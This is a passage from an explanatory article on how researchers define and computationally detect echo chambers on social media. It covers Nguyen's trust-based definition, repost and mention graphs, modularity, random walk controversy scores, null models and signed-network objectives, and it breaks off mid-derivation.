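# Detecting echo chambers on social media from posts and networks, and the difficulty of measuring emotion and social ties

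## What an echo chamber is and what platform data can show of it

An echo chamber is a group of people who share an opinion, hear it mostly from one another, and discount what outsiders say against it. The idea is older than social media, but social media made it far more prominent. People with the same views can now find each other at any distance, and platforms record who follows whom, who shares whose posts, who replies to whom, and what everybody writes. Computer scientists use these records to look for echo chambers automatically. In *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey of this computational work, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the field still has no single canonical definition of an echo chamber, so each study has to explain how it measures one.

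In 2018, Italian politicians were arguing over whether to relax a rule that made vaccination a condition of school attendance. For *Falling into the Echo Chamber* (2020), Cossard, De Francisci Morales and colleagues collected 818,668 posts about vaccines from 102,017 users of Twitter (now X) over 250 days. They connected two users if one had reposted the other (passed on a message unchanged) at least twice. Most of the connected users fell into two clusters. Cossard and colleagues checked where the prominent members of each cluster stood on vaccines, then labelled 6,065 users as sceptics and 11,334 as advocates.

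Suppose a detector flags the 6,065 sceptics as an echo chamber. For the flag to be right, three things must be true. First, the sceptics must agree about vaccines. They might agree only about the government of the day, since well-known politicians were among the main actors in the debate. Second, they must deal mainly with each other and little with everyone else. Third, they must dismiss sources such as doctors or health ministries when they do hear from them. Reposts provide some evidence about the first two conditions but none about the third, which matters most in the account of echo chambers that philosophers now use.

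### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The usual starting point is *Echo Chamber* (2008), a study of conservative media in the United States by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella. They defined an echo chamber as "a bounded, enclosed media space" that can "magnify the messages delivered within it and insulate them from rebuttal". "Insulate" could mean that people never encounter the rebuttal, or that they encounter it without being persuaded. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a Reuters Institute review of social-science research, gives the first meaning, lack of exposure, which most empirical researchers adopt. For instance, someone on the right never comes across a centrist or left-wing view.

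The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), argues that this misses what Jamieson and Cappella had found. By their account, the talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh, one of their main cases, attacked the "mainstream media" so consistently that his followers had hardly any other source left to believe. They say he also gave familiar words private meanings and answered opposing views in a way that cast doubt on the integrity of anyone who held them. Nguyen therefore defines an echo chamber as a community with a large gap in trust between members and non-members. Members treat outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest, and give each other extra trust. To belong, a person has to accept a core set of beliefs, some of which justify the gap.

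Nguyen distinguishes echo chambers from epistemic bubbles, which are networks where relevant voices are simply missing ("epistemic" means related to knowledge). A bubble can form without anyone intending it. A person whose friends are all professors of aesthetics will hear all about new opera but may miss what is happening in rap, or the country's slide into fascism.

Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers differ in how their members respond to outside views. Someone in an epistemic bubble has no prior reason to dismiss such views, so exposure can burst the bubble. In an echo chamber, exposure may do nothing or even strengthen the belief, because members have learned to expect contradiction. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory from a Reddit forum whose members believed that Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama were behind a child-trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant. One member,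 Edgar Welch, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate, satisfied himself that it held no children, and surrendered to the police. Although this refutation came from one of their own, the other members concluded that Welch was a paid actor. A log of what they read would have included the contrary evidence.

Nguyen's distinction is conceptual, and a real community can leave out some voices while discrediting others. Members of an echo chamber distrust outsiders because they are outsiders, whatever their record. Distrust can be reasonable on other grounds. Everyone relies on specialists whose work they cannot check and rejects some sources on sight, and an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise would have done well to distrust most people. Because the definition depends on the reason for the distrust, it is even harder to apply from a distance. An Italian vaccine advocate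 who ignores the sceptics might belong to an echo chamber, might never have come across them, or might have read their arguments and found them bad.

### Filter bubbles, homophily and polarization

A filter bubble is different from an echo chamber, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The activist Eli Pariser introduced "filter bubble" in 2011 to describe the worry that personalised search results and feeds would create "a unique universe of information for each of us". A filter bubble forms around one user when a ranking system selects a narrow range of content based on that user's past behaviour. It requires neither a group nor distrust. Impiccichè and Viviani (2024), in *Comparing Echo Chamber Detection Metrics*, distinguish the two by social interaction, which an echo chamber depends on and a filter bubble lacks.

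Authors disagree about whether a filter bubble is a kind of echo chamber. Nguyen classes it as an epistemic bubble produced by technology, and so not as an echo chamber. The Reuters Institute defines it as an echo chamber produced by ranking algorithms, without any active choice by the user. The answer depends on whether insulation means a lack of exposure or a lack of trust.

Homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, and selective exposure, the tendency to choose information that fits one's existing beliefs, can both contribute to either condition. Neither amounts to an echo chamber, because a person can befriend only fellow believers, read only agreeable newspapers, and still listen to a stranger who offers good evidence.

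A population is polarized when its opinion splits into opposing camps with little middle ground. Political scientists separate ideological polarization, the extent of disagreement over issues, from affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of the other political side. Polarized camps are not necessarily closed off from each other, since they can strongly dislike each other and still argue regularly. Echo chambers can also exist without polarization. In *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media*, Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues (2021) list political polarization among the common attributes of echo chambers but warn against treating the terms as interchangeable. They describe believers in a flat earth as an echo chamber, although the shape of the earth does not divide the public into two camps.

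### From definitions to data

Most detectors start from a social graph, in which each user is a node and each follow, repost, mention or reply is an edge from one user to another. The same users can yield quite different graphs depending on which interactions count as edges. Cossard and colleagues, for example, built separate graphs from reposts, mentions (posts that include another user's name) and follows. A community is a set of nodes with more edges among themselves than to the rest of the graph, although *Trends and Topics* (Cau, Morini and Rossetti, 2023) points out that researchers have not agreed on an exact definition.

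Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as compulsory vaccination. Sentiment is whether the wording is positive, negative or neutral, regardless of stance. For example, a parent who writes "Wonderful news, unvaccinated children can go back to school" expresses positive sentiment but a stance against compulsory vaccination. A leaning is a number that represents a user's position on an issue, for example from 0 for a firm sceptic to 1 for a firm advocate. It is often an average over what the user posts or shares. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a user. Similar texts or users have embeddings that are close together, so a program can compare two posts even if they have no words in common.

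Definitions of an echo chamber combine four conditions: a shared opinion, dense ties inside the group, few ties to the outside, and distrust of outsiders. Computational definitions tend to leave out distrust. Morini, Pollacci and Rossetti (2021), in *Toward a Standard Approach for Echo Chamber Detection*, define an echo chamber as a subset of users who share an ideology and are densely connected, mainly to each other. Cau and colleagues use nearly the same definition. Wang and colleagues' formal definition requires that a user have enough neighbours in the graph, that all the neighbours hold beliefs close to the user's own, and that the user's feed come from them. It does not include trust either. Alatawi and colleagues do include distrust, requiring that members "exclude and discredit other viewpoints".

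| Condition | Where researchers can look | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opinion | Text of posts, links to news outlets, reposts | Whether a link or repost means agreement |
| Dense internal ties | Follows, reposts, mentions and replies among members | Whether members read what they follow, and whether a reply is friendly |
| Few outside ties | Lack of follows, reposts, mentions and replies across the boundary | What members see in recommendations, on other platforms and offline |
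| Distrust of outsiders | No direct record; hostile replies and attacks on sources give hints | Whether the writer disbelieves the source or only dislikes it |

Researchers can end up using the same data as evidence of both shared opinions and social ties. In the Italian study, Cossard and colleagues used the repost graph to group users into clusters, then assigned each user the stance of the cluster's prominent members. They were aware of the problem and had five annotators who knew the debate label a random sample of 100 users by hand. The text of posts gives more independent evidence of opinion, but it needs labels. Cau and colleagues caution that researchers often leave the labeling to unsupervised language-processing methods, which cannot guarantee correct labels.

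How researchers measure social ties depends largely on what the platform reveals. Reddit does not show who follows whom, so Morini and colleagues connect users who reply to one another. They also doubt that users read everything from the accounts they follow. A reply is proof of contact, but it can be an insult, whereas researchers commonly interpret a repost as an endorsement.

Showing that a group has few outside ties is harder, because it means proving an absence. Wang and colleagues note that the feed on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social app, consists mostly of posts from a user's own contacts. The contact list is therefore a fair guide to what the user sees. On TikTok or YouTube, a recommender system picks the content, so a list of follows is a much poorer guide. The Reuters Institute argues that data from a single platform can never establish an echo chamber. Someone may spend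 hours in a fiercely partisan community on Twitter and still see other news on Facebook, or read only partisan newspapers but also watch the BBC. This objection seems right if the claim is about all the information a person gets, and it is one source of the dispute over how common echo chambers are. It does not apply to the narrower claim that a group keeps to itself on Twitter.

Platform data are weakest on distrust, because platforms record follows and reposts but not disbelief. In the Italian vaccination debate, the sceptics mentioned the advocates heavily, usually to criticise them, while the advocates mostly ignored the sceptics. On Nguyen's account, the sceptics could be the better candidate for an echo chamber even though edge counts make them look more open, because frequent hostile contact is compatible with a complete refusal to believe the other side. But criticism does not prove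 distrust. The sceptics also shared links to Italy's national institute of public health, citing its official measles vaccination rates to argue that vaccination was not declining. They may have trusted the figures or just found them useful in an argument, and the links don't show which. The advocates' silence is also hard to interpret. Cossard and colleagues suggest that it could have been a deliberate policy or a missed opportunity.

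Having few outside ties is not the same as distrusting outsiders, so a detector that relies on ties will make errors in both directions. It will miss a group whose members constantly argue with outsiders but believe none of them, and it will flag a group of friends who have never met the opposing view but would give it a fair hearing. Text is probably the best place to look for evidence of distrust. Nguyen expects people inside an echo chamber to say bluntly which sources are lying, and such statements do appear in posts. They are hard to turn into a measure of trust, however, because many members never make them, and a user who calls a newspaper corrupt may still rely on most of what it prints.

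### Whole networks, groups and single users

Detectors also differ in scale. Morini and colleagues distinguish macro-scale (the whole network), meso-scale (the group) and micro-scale (the individual user) detection.

Whole-network detection, the method used in the Italian study, tests whether a whole debate divides into two separate sides. It gives a clear overall picture, but it misses differences within each side and often divides users into two sides whether or not everyone fits. In the Italian study, about 5 per cent of users were discussing the vaccination of cats and dogs and did not fall consistently on either side.

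Group-level detection looks for subsets of the graph that meet the conditions. It can find several echo chambers with the same opinion, or none, and can leave most users outside all of them. Morini and colleagues prefer it because they think it unrealistic that everyone in a controversy is in an echo chamber. The 6,065 Italian sceptics, for example, might include a tight circle of campaigners and many more people who reposted a few complaints about school rules. Labelling the whole side an echo chamber would treat both groups alike.

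User-level detection examines people one at a time, for instance by measuring how one-sided each person's shared news is. Cau and colleagues also count as user-level the studies that compare a user's leaning with the leanings of the user's neighbours. A measure that uses only a person's own posts needs no graph, so it can be used when a platform hides the links between users. But it cannot distinguish someone who shares only partisan articles within a close community of believers from someone who shares the same articles and has no followers. Morini and colleagues conclude that the traces of a single user cannot establish an echo chamber. A score for one person's news sharing is closer to a measure of selective exposure.

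## Detection from the network of follows, reposts and replies

Detectors that use only the network usually build a social graph from one kind of interaction, divide its users into groups, and calculate a controversy score, which measures how separate the groups are. Because they ignore the words of the posts, they can run unchanged in any language. But they also have no direct evidence of opinion, so interpreting the score depends on what a link between users means and how much separation would arise by chance.

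### Reposts and mentions

In *Political Polarization on Twitter*, Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011) showed how much the choice of edge matters. They collected 252,300 posts with political hashtags, written by more than 45,000 users in the six weeks before the United States midterm elections of November 2010. They built one graph that linked users if either had reposted the other, and a second that linked users if either had mentioned the other, including in a reply.

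The researchers divided each graph in two by label propagation, in which every user repeatedly takes on the group label most common among their neighbours. One researcher then read the posts of 1,000 random users who appeared in both graphs and judged whether each leaned left or right, and a second repeated the work. The repost graph had split mostly by political leaning, with one group 93 per cent right-leaning and the other 80 per cent left-leaning. In the mention graph, more than 97 per cent of users fell into a single group, which was about 52 per cent right-leaning and 40 per cent left-leaning.

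Conover and colleagues also compared the number of links among the hand-labelled users with the number expected if people linked to each other regardless of politics. A ratio of 1 between the two numbers would mean that politics made no difference. Repost links run from the original author to the reposter, and mention links run from the writer to the person mentioned.

| Link | Reposts | Mentions |
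|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 1.70 | 1.23 |
| Left to right | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Right to left | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Right to right | 2.32 | 1.31 |

Left- and right-leaning users almost never reposted each other's posts, but they addressed each other fairly often. Conover and colleagues suspect that hashtags explain much of this. Some users added the other side's hashtags to partisan posts, so opponents saw those posts and might answer them, though they would not repost them. Users who mixed hashtags from both sides did send and receive more mentions across the divide, but this is only a correlation. People who enjoy arguing with opponents might be more likely both to mix hashtags and to exchange mentions with the other side.

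For the same debate, a detector would therefore find two closed groups in the repost graph and one mixed group in the mention graph. The repost graph records endorsement and the mention graph records contact, so neither is the correct one to use in general. Conover and colleagues describe much of the content as disparaging of the other side, so the mixed mention graph does not show that the two sides trusted each other.

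Most later work on controversy uses reposts. In *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015) found that mention graphs were too sparse for short-lived topics and that adding mentions to the repost graph brought no noticeable improvement. They also found that a single repost was too weak a signal, so they drew an edge between two users only when there were at least two reposts between them.

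### Dividing the graph

The usual measure of how well a division fits a graph is modularity. It is the share of edges that fall inside groups, minus the share to expect if the edges were random but every user kept the same number of them:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here m is the number of edges in the whole graph and L is the number of edges inside group c. A user's degree is the number of edges the user has, and d is the sum of the degrees of the users in group c.

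In a network of six users, users 1, 2 and 3 all have edges to one another, and so do users 4, 5 and 6. A seventh edge, between users 3 and 4, joins the two triangles. Each triangle contains three of the seven edges, and the degrees of its users add up to 7, half the network's total of 14. Dividing the network into the two triangles gives a modularity of 2(3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Moving user 3 into the other group lowers it to 0.12, and putting all six users in one group gives 0.

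Checking every possible division is out of the question for a graph of thousands of users, so researchers rely on algorithms that search for a good one:

- **Louvain** starts with each user alone. It moves users one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises modularity most, until no move helps. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process.
- **Infomap** uses a random walk, which moves from user to user along randomly chosen edges. It looks for the division that allows the shortest description of the walk. Groups can reuse the same short codes for their members, much as towns reuse street names, but each change of group needs an extra code. In the two triangles, the walk crosses the bridge on only one step in seven, so few extra codes are necessary.
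- **Walktrap** uses many short random walks. Two users count as similar if walks from them have similar chances of reaching everyone else. The algorithm merges the most similar groups step by step, and researchers usually keep the stage with the highest modularity.

These algorithms set the number of groups automatically, but most controversy scores need exactly two. Garimella and colleagues therefore used METIS, a program that looks for two large groups with as few edges between them as possible and returns two groups even if the debate does not have two sides.

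Modularity can also miss small groups in large graphs, a problem called the resolution limit. Suppose the two triangles are part of a larger debate, and all the additional edges are among other people. Merging the triangles raises modularity once the whole graph has at least 25 edges, even though the connections among the six users haven't changed. This happens because, in a large graph, even a single edge between two small groups is more than expected by chance. A small circle of campaigners could therefore be merged into a larger group.

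None of these algorithms checks whether the members of a group share an opinion, and some researchers have written objectives for echo chambers alone.

### Random walk controversy

Garimella and colleagues wanted to measure how likely a user on one side is to come across prominent users on the other. Their score, random walk controversy (RWC), starts by picking the users with the highest degree on each side. A random walk begins on a side chosen by coin toss, at a random user there, and stops when it reaches any prominent account. If X and Y are the two sides, P(XY) is the probability that a walk started on side X, given that it ended on side Y. The score is

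$$RWC = P(XX)\,P(YY) - P(XY)\,P(YX)$$

It is close to 1 if walks rarely cross between the sides, and close to 0 if they cross as often as they stay.

Suppose users 1 and 6 are the prominent accounts in the earlier example of two triangles. A walk that starts at user 1 ends there immediately. Walks from users 2 and 3 end at user 1 with probabilities 6/7 and 5/7. The average for the three users is therefore 6/7, and by symmetry it is the same on the other side. So RWC is (6/7)² − (1/7)² = 5/7, or about 0.71.

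If the prominent accounts are users 3 and 4 instead, RWC is 1, its maximum. Any walk from the first triangle must pass through user 3 before it can cross, and it stops there. The rule does select users 3 and 4, because they have the most edges. So the score indicates perfect separation even though the two most prominent people in this debate are in direct contact. Larger graphs usually have many crossing points, so the effect should rarely be this stark. But the choice of accounts remains a weakness. Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, object that there is no principled way to decide who counts as influential or how many such accounts to pick.

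Garimella and colleagues tested the random walk controversy (RWC) score on 20 Twitter topics from 2015. Ten were controversial, such as a ban on beef in India and the riots in Baltimore. The other ten were not, and included a music festival, Mother's Day and the crash of a Germanwings airliner. They expanded each hashtag into a set of related ones, because opposing sides often use different tags. For a speech by Benjamin Netanyahu to the US Congress, this found both #istandwithisrael and #shutupbibi. RWC separated the controversial topics from the others better than any other score they tested, on both repost and follow graphs.

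This test was small. The researchers picked the 20 topics themselves and had used eight of them while developing the scores. In *A Framework for Quantifying Controversy of Social Network Debates Using Attributed Networks*, Emamgholizadeh, Nourizade and colleagues (2020) later reported that neither RWC nor their own method, which adds the content of posts to the walk, did better than random choice at detecting controversial topics in Garimella and colleagues' own data.

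A high RWC score does not necessarily indicate an echo chamber. When Garimella and colleagues ran RWC on 924 trending hashtags, most scored around zero. Among those they singled out as controversial were #nationalfriedchickenday (0.39), because of an argument between meat eaters and vegetarians, and #communityshield (0.31), because of rival football fans. These topics did have two sides, but that is very different from a community that teaches its members to distrust outsiders.

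Changes over time are hard to interpret too. Garimella and colleagues calculated daily RWC scores for 56 days of Venezuelan politics around the death of President Hugo Chávez in 2013. The score dropped on the day he died and rose afterwards, as the government and the opposition fought over the coming election. The shock may have brought Venezuelans together, but the score could also have dropped while they remained as divided as before, because many people from other countries were reposting the news that day and were included in the graph.

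The walk can also score individual users. With users 1 and 6 as the prominent accounts, a walk from user 2 has a 1/7 chance of ending on the other side and a walk from user 3 has a 2/7 chance, so user 3 is a little less one-sided. Garimella and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 500 users and found only fair agreement (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

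### Estimating ideology from follows

If researchers use the same repost graph to find groups and to estimate their members' opinions, the two will agree partly because they come from the same data. Estimating opinions from follows instead avoids this problem. In *Tweeting From Left to Right*, Barberá, Jost and colleagues (2015) estimated the ideology of 3.8 million Twitter users from the political accounts they followed, then separately examined who reposted whom.

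The method assumes that people prefer to follow politicians and news outlets close to their own position. In Barberá's model, the probability that user i follows political account j is

$$P(i \text{ follows } j) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\alpha_j + \beta_i - \gamma(\theta_i - \phi_j)^2\right)$$

The user's position is θ and the account's is φ, both on a single left-right scale. The further apart they are, the less likely the user is to follow the account. α allows for the account's popularity, since many people follow a president they dislike, and β allows for the user's interest in politics. γ sets how much distance matters, and the inverse logit turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the model gives the positions that best explain all the follows at once.

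Barberá and colleagues applied these estimates to nearly 150 million posts on 12 topics. People mostly reposted others of similar ideology when the topic was the 2012 presidential election or the 2013 government shutdown, but this tendency was much weaker for the Boston Marathon bombing and the Super Bowl. Discussion of the 2012 school shooting in Newtown began as a broad national conversation and became polarized later. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to repost people of the opposing ideology.

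These results are a good reason not to conclude from one topic that a person lives in an echo chamber. A user could repost only fellow partisans on the shutdown but repost anyone on the Super Bowl. However, the method only works for users who follow some political accounts, and it can assign the wrong political position to a journalist who follows one party for work.

Tien and colleagues (2020), in *Online reactions to the 2017 'Unite the right' rally in Charlottesville*, used a similar combination. They placed users on a left-right scale according to the media accounts they followed, and found communities in the repost graph with a Louvain-type algorithm. They then used the average media score of each community to infer which side it was on. Because the leanings came from follows and the communities from reposts, neither determined the other.

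### Division without antagonism

Interian, Marzo and colleagues (2023) warn in *Network polarization, filter bubbles, and echo chambers* against confusing community detection with measuring polarization. Community detection assigns people to groups. Researchers measuring polarization usually start from known or estimated groups and assess how strong the ties are within and between them.

In *A Measure of Polarization on Social Media Networks Based on Community Boundaries* (2013), Guerra, Meira and colleagues object to using modularity to measure polarization because they found that networks without any antagonism can also divide into fairly modular communities. For example, people in two departments may talk mostly to colleagues in their own department because they share an office with them, without any ill will towards the other department.

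Guerra and colleagues therefore look at the boundary between two groups. A user is on the boundary if the user has at least one edge to the other group and at least one edge to a member of the user's own group who has no edges across. All other users are internal. The reasoning is that people in contact with both groups will, if the groups are hostile, stick more to the internal members of their own. The score is

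$$\operatorname{mean}_{u \in B}\left(\frac{N_u}{N_u + M_u}\right) - \frac{1}{2}$$

B is the set of boundary users. For each of them, N is the number of edges to internal users and M is the number to other boundary users. A score of 0 means that the two kinds of edge balance on average, and a negative score means that boundary users tend to connect more to each other than to internal users.

In the two triangles, users 3 and 4 form the boundary. Each has two edges to internal users and one to the other boundary user, so the score is 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17. Guerra and colleagues also found that polarized networks tend to have few popular users on the boundary. The triangles look unpolarized by that standard, since their two best-connected users form the boundary, but the graph has the maximum RWC score.

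Garimella and colleagues compared the two scores on seven networks from earlier studies. Five of these, including both uncontroversial ones, came from Guerra and colleagues' work.

| Network | Controversial? | RWC | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between US political blogs | Yes | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Reposts before the 2010 US midterms | Yes | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Reposts about gun control | Yes | 0.70 | 0.24 |
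| Reposts about two Brazilian football clubs | Yes | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Ties in a karate club of 34 people | Yes | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Facebook ties at a Brazilian university | No | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Reposts about two New York sports teams | No | 0.34 | 0.01 |

The boundary score separates the two kinds of network cleanly here, and RWC would too without the karate club. But on the repost graphs of Garimella and colleagues' 20 hashtags, the boundary score barely distinguished controversial topics from the rest. Each score did well on the data its inventors had chosen, which is only weak evidence that either would work on a new topic.

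Stępień, Janik and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Polarization Is It?*, ran an experiment that supports Guerra and colleagues' objection to modularity. They used networks of calls and text messages among about 190 students, whose parents' income had almost no relation to their views on political and social questions. A program then rewired the networks so that students from similarly wealthy families had more contact, without changing anyone's opinions or number of contacts. Modularity, which is calculated from structure alone, rose sharply, and income sorting accounted for 65 to 80 per cent of the variation in the score. Scores that took opinions into account mostly stayed flat. Someone who defines polarization as social segregation could accept the modularity result, but someone using modularity to detect echo chambers would have mistaken a class divide for a political one.

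The boundary score is still an indirect sign of antagonism, because it also counts edges without distinguishing friendly ones from hostile ones. A graph with signed edges could address this by marking agreement as positive and disagreement as negative. Garimella and colleagues tried this by treating reposts as positive and mentions as negative, but the resulting groups were worse than those from reposts alone. The poor result may come more from treating mentions as negative than from using signed edges, since many mentions are friendly.

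### Comparing a network with chance

A modularity of 0.5 is hard to interpret unless we know what a network with no real division would score. Researchers estimate this with a null model, which generates random networks that share some features with the real one. Conover and colleagues shuffled each of their graphs 1,000 times while keeping every user's number of connections, then divided each shuffled version into groups. The repost graph had a modularity of 0.48, about 11 standard deviations above its shuffled average. The mention graph had a modularity of 0.17, about two standard deviations above its shuffled average. Comparing each graph with its shuffled versions is much more informative than comparing the raw values, because the two graphs differed in size and density.

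*Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) tested eight polarization scores, including modularity, random walk controversy (RWC) and the boundary score, on 203 Twitter repost networks. Of these, 183 came from the 2019 Finnish parliamentary elections and 20 from Garimella and colleagues. All eight scores were high for random networks about as sparse as the real ones. For four of the scores, including modularity and the boundary score, the number of users and edges alone predicted much of the real network's score. The typical network in the collection had about three edges per user, and shuffled networks with fewer than four edges per user had an average RWC of about 0.45.

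A raw random walk controversy (RWC) score can be misleading. The network of a British election debate scored 0.57, and its shuffled versions averaged 0.27, so about half the score came from the network's size and degrees alone. The network of a Finnish debate on a transgender law scored higher, at 0.68, but its shuffled versions averaged 0.74. Some accounts in the Finnish network had very many edges, and such accounts trap random walks on the side where the walks start.

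Random networks can get high scores for two reasons. One is that the algorithm searches for divisions that cut few edges, and in a sparse graph some divisions do so by chance. This explains two seemingly contradictory results about modularity in random graphs. Modularity averaged zero when Preti and colleagues assigned users to sides at random, but reached about 0.5 when Salloum and colleagues let an algorithm choose the sides.

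The other reason lies in the formulas. Suppose all six users in the example have edges to one another, and users 1 and 6 are still the prominent accounts. The network then has no division, and a walk from any of the other four users is equally likely to end at either account. But a walk that starts at user 1 or 6 has already reached its own side's prominent account, so RWC is (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 1/3. Preti and colleagues traced the bias of RWC in random networks to this overlap between starting points and targets. If walks may not start at prominent accounts, the score for the six fully connected users falls to 0. For the two triangles, it falls only from 5/7 to 4/7 with users 1 and 6 as prominent accounts, and stays at 1 with users 3 and 4.

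Group size causes a similar problem for the E-I index, which compares the number of edges between groups with the number inside them. If 90 per cent of users are on one side, 82 per cent of random edges will fall inside a group and 18 per cent between groups. The difference is 0.64, which is the average that Preti and colleagues found in random networks with this split. An adaptive version that adjusts for group sizes averaged almost exactly zero.

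Salloum and colleagues propose correcting a network's score by shuffling the network many times, dividing each shuffled version again, and subtracting the average score of the shuffled versions from the real one. To test this, they labelled the Finnish networks as polarized or not by reading samples of posts, and used Garimella and colleagues' labels for the rest. They measured accuracy with a Gini coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The uncorrected scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.53, with RWC at 0.34. The correction improved them by between 38 and 220 per cent, and every corrected score beat the best uncorrected one. The plain E-I index was among the best after correction, so the correction mattered more than how sophisticated the score was.

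The labels record dispute and criticism in the posts, not closed groups or distrust. The researchers also automatically counted every network with an election hashtag as polarized. All the networks came from Twitter, and scores of this kind have failed on Reddit.

Preti and colleagues think that subtracting a baseline from shuffled networks afterwards is the wrong approach, because the result depends on which features the shuffling preserves and on whether the researcher divides each shuffled network into groups again or keeps the original groups. They also tested the correction on artificial networks with a known answer, such as two cliques of opposite colours joined by a chain, and found that it often moved scores further from that answer. Their alternative, DSP, drops prominent accounts and starts walks from every user. It averages how much of the information reaching each user comes from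 their own side rather than the other, with weights that allow for group size. In theory, its average score is zero for random networks with randomly assigned sides.

On the 183 Finnish networks, DSP distinguished polarized from unpolarized debates about as well as RWC did, and Preti and colleagues were not trying to show that it was better. DSP's guarantee holds only if the sides are independent of the edges, so it doesn't cover sides that an algorithm has picked to fit them. If METIS or Louvain has divided the graph, it still seems necessary to compare it with networks that have been shuffled and then divided again.

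Null models can also change the interpretation of earlier findings. *The Ebb and Flow of Controversial Debates on Social Media* (2017), which builds on Garimella and colleagues' RWC score, reports that RWC rises on days when more users discuss a controversial topic. It also states that the expected RWC does not depend on the number of users, but Salloum and colleagues found that larger random graphs score lower than smaller ones with the same average degree. This bias would lower the scores on busy days, so it cannot explain the rise. But busy days might also produce accounts with huge numbers of reposts, which raise RWC. Comparing each day's network with shuffled versions of it would help to show whether these accounts explain the rise.

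A null model can test individual links as well as whole networks. *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers* (Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi, 2023) uses one that is as random as possible while preserving certain features of the data. Such models typically keep, on average, how active each user is and how popular each account or article is. Two popular politicians will share many reposters by chance, so the method links them only if they share significantly more than the model predicts.

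Pratelli and colleagues applied this test to 1.87 million Italian posts about Covid-19 vaccination from 136,000 users in September 2021. They first grouped verified accounts, mostly politicians, journalists and celebrities, by the reposters they had in common, then used reposts to extend the groups to everyone else. Separately, they grouped users who had shared significantly more of the same web links than chance would predict. To count as an echo chamber, users had to be grouped together both times and be connected to each other through reposts.

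Only 473 users qualified, or about 0.35 per cent. All of them were in the community around two right-wing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Lega. They were few but were involved in about 288,000 reposts, compared with 569,000 by the rest of that community. Their neighbours in the graph were also much more likely to repost one another. The clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible links among a user's neighbours that exist, was 0.56 for these users and 0.16 for the community as a whole.

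Differences in method largely explain the contrast with the earlier Italian vaccination study, in which Cossard and colleagues sorted thousands of users into two sides. Only about 33,000 of the 136,000 users shared any web link, so the rest could not have qualified, whatever they read or believed. Users who post only occasionally would also struggle to pass a significance test. The 0.35 per cent is best read as the share of users for whom the evidence was strong, and the true share could be much higher.

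Small groups are also hard to assess with whole-network scores. Stępień and colleagues generated networks with a majority and a minority that had the same internal structure and the same rule for assigning opinions. The minority came out as more polarized than the majority on five of the eight scores they tested. When the minority was a tenth or a fifth of the majority's size, modularity based on structure alone did not detect a polarized minority in any trial, and most other scores were unreliable. They did not test RWC. They recommend checking that a score can detect a group of the relevant size before interpreting the score, and reporting the size and density of the surrounding majority.

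## Mathematical definitions of the group to be found

Community detection assigns everyone in a network to a group. Someone looking for an echo chamber wants to find a single group, and needs to know how its members treat each other and outsiders, but not how outsiders treat each other. Two papers from 2026 therefore replace modularity with formulas written for echo chambers, and search for the group that best fits the formula.

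### One group against everyone else

Bexeit, Perera and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Objective of Echo Chamber Detection*, start from a graph with signed edges. The weight w of the edge between users i and j is positive if they reinforce each other, negative if they are antagonistic, and zero if they don't interact. The score of a candidate group A is

$$f(A) = \sum_{i<j;\; i,j \in A} w_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{i \in A,\; j \notin A} w_{ij}$$

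Friendly edges inside the group and hostile edges to outsiders raise the score f, while hostile edges inside and friendly edges to outsiders lower it. In the network of two triangles, users 1, 2 and 3 have three friendly edges among themselves and one from user 3 to user 4, an outsider, so f is 2. If that edge were hostile, f would be 4.

A common objective for community detection also counts the edges among the outsiders. For the two triangles it equals 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. If the edges among users 4, 5 and 6 are removed, f for the group of users 1, 2 and 3 is still 2, but the community detection objective drops from 5 to 2. This objective also always has the same value for a group and for everyone outside it, so it cannot be used to tell which of the two is the echo chamber. By contrast, f is now 2 for users 1, 2 and 3 and −1 for users 4, 5 and 6.

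*Discovering Polarized Communities in Signed Networks* (Bonchi, Galimberti and colleagues, 2019) formalised the search for two opposing groups, with mostly positive (friendly) edges inside each and mostly negative (hostile) edges between them. Bexeit and colleagues believe they are the first to formalise the objective of echo chamber detection, but given this earlier work, that is true at most for one group set against everyone else. The 2019 formula leaves neutral users out of both groups and ignores all edges to them. In a network of 219 members of the US Congress, Bonchi and colleagues found opposing groups of 34 and 37. More than 98 per cent of the edges within the groups were positive, and 78 per cent of those between them were negative.

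Bonchi and colleagues also divide their score by the number of people in the two groups, so adding people who contribute little lowers the score. The formula for f has no such penalty for size. If A is the entire network of two triangles, there are no outsiders and f is 7, compared with 2 for a single triangle. Even with a hostile edge between the triangles, the whole network scores 5 and a single triangle scores 4. Bexeit and colleagues therefore have to fix the size of the group in advance.

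### Searching for the best group

Even with a fixed size, there are far too many possible groups to check one by one. Bexeit and colleagues first rewrite f in a form that standard optimisation methods can handle. Let x be −1 for a member of the group and 1 for anyone else, so that s = (1 − x)/2 is 1 for members and 0 for non-members. A pair of users should contribute w to the score if both are members, −w if exactly one is, and nothing if neither is. The expression 3s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub> − s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub> equals 1, −1 and 0 in those three cases. Multiplying it by w, substituting for s and adding up all pairs gives

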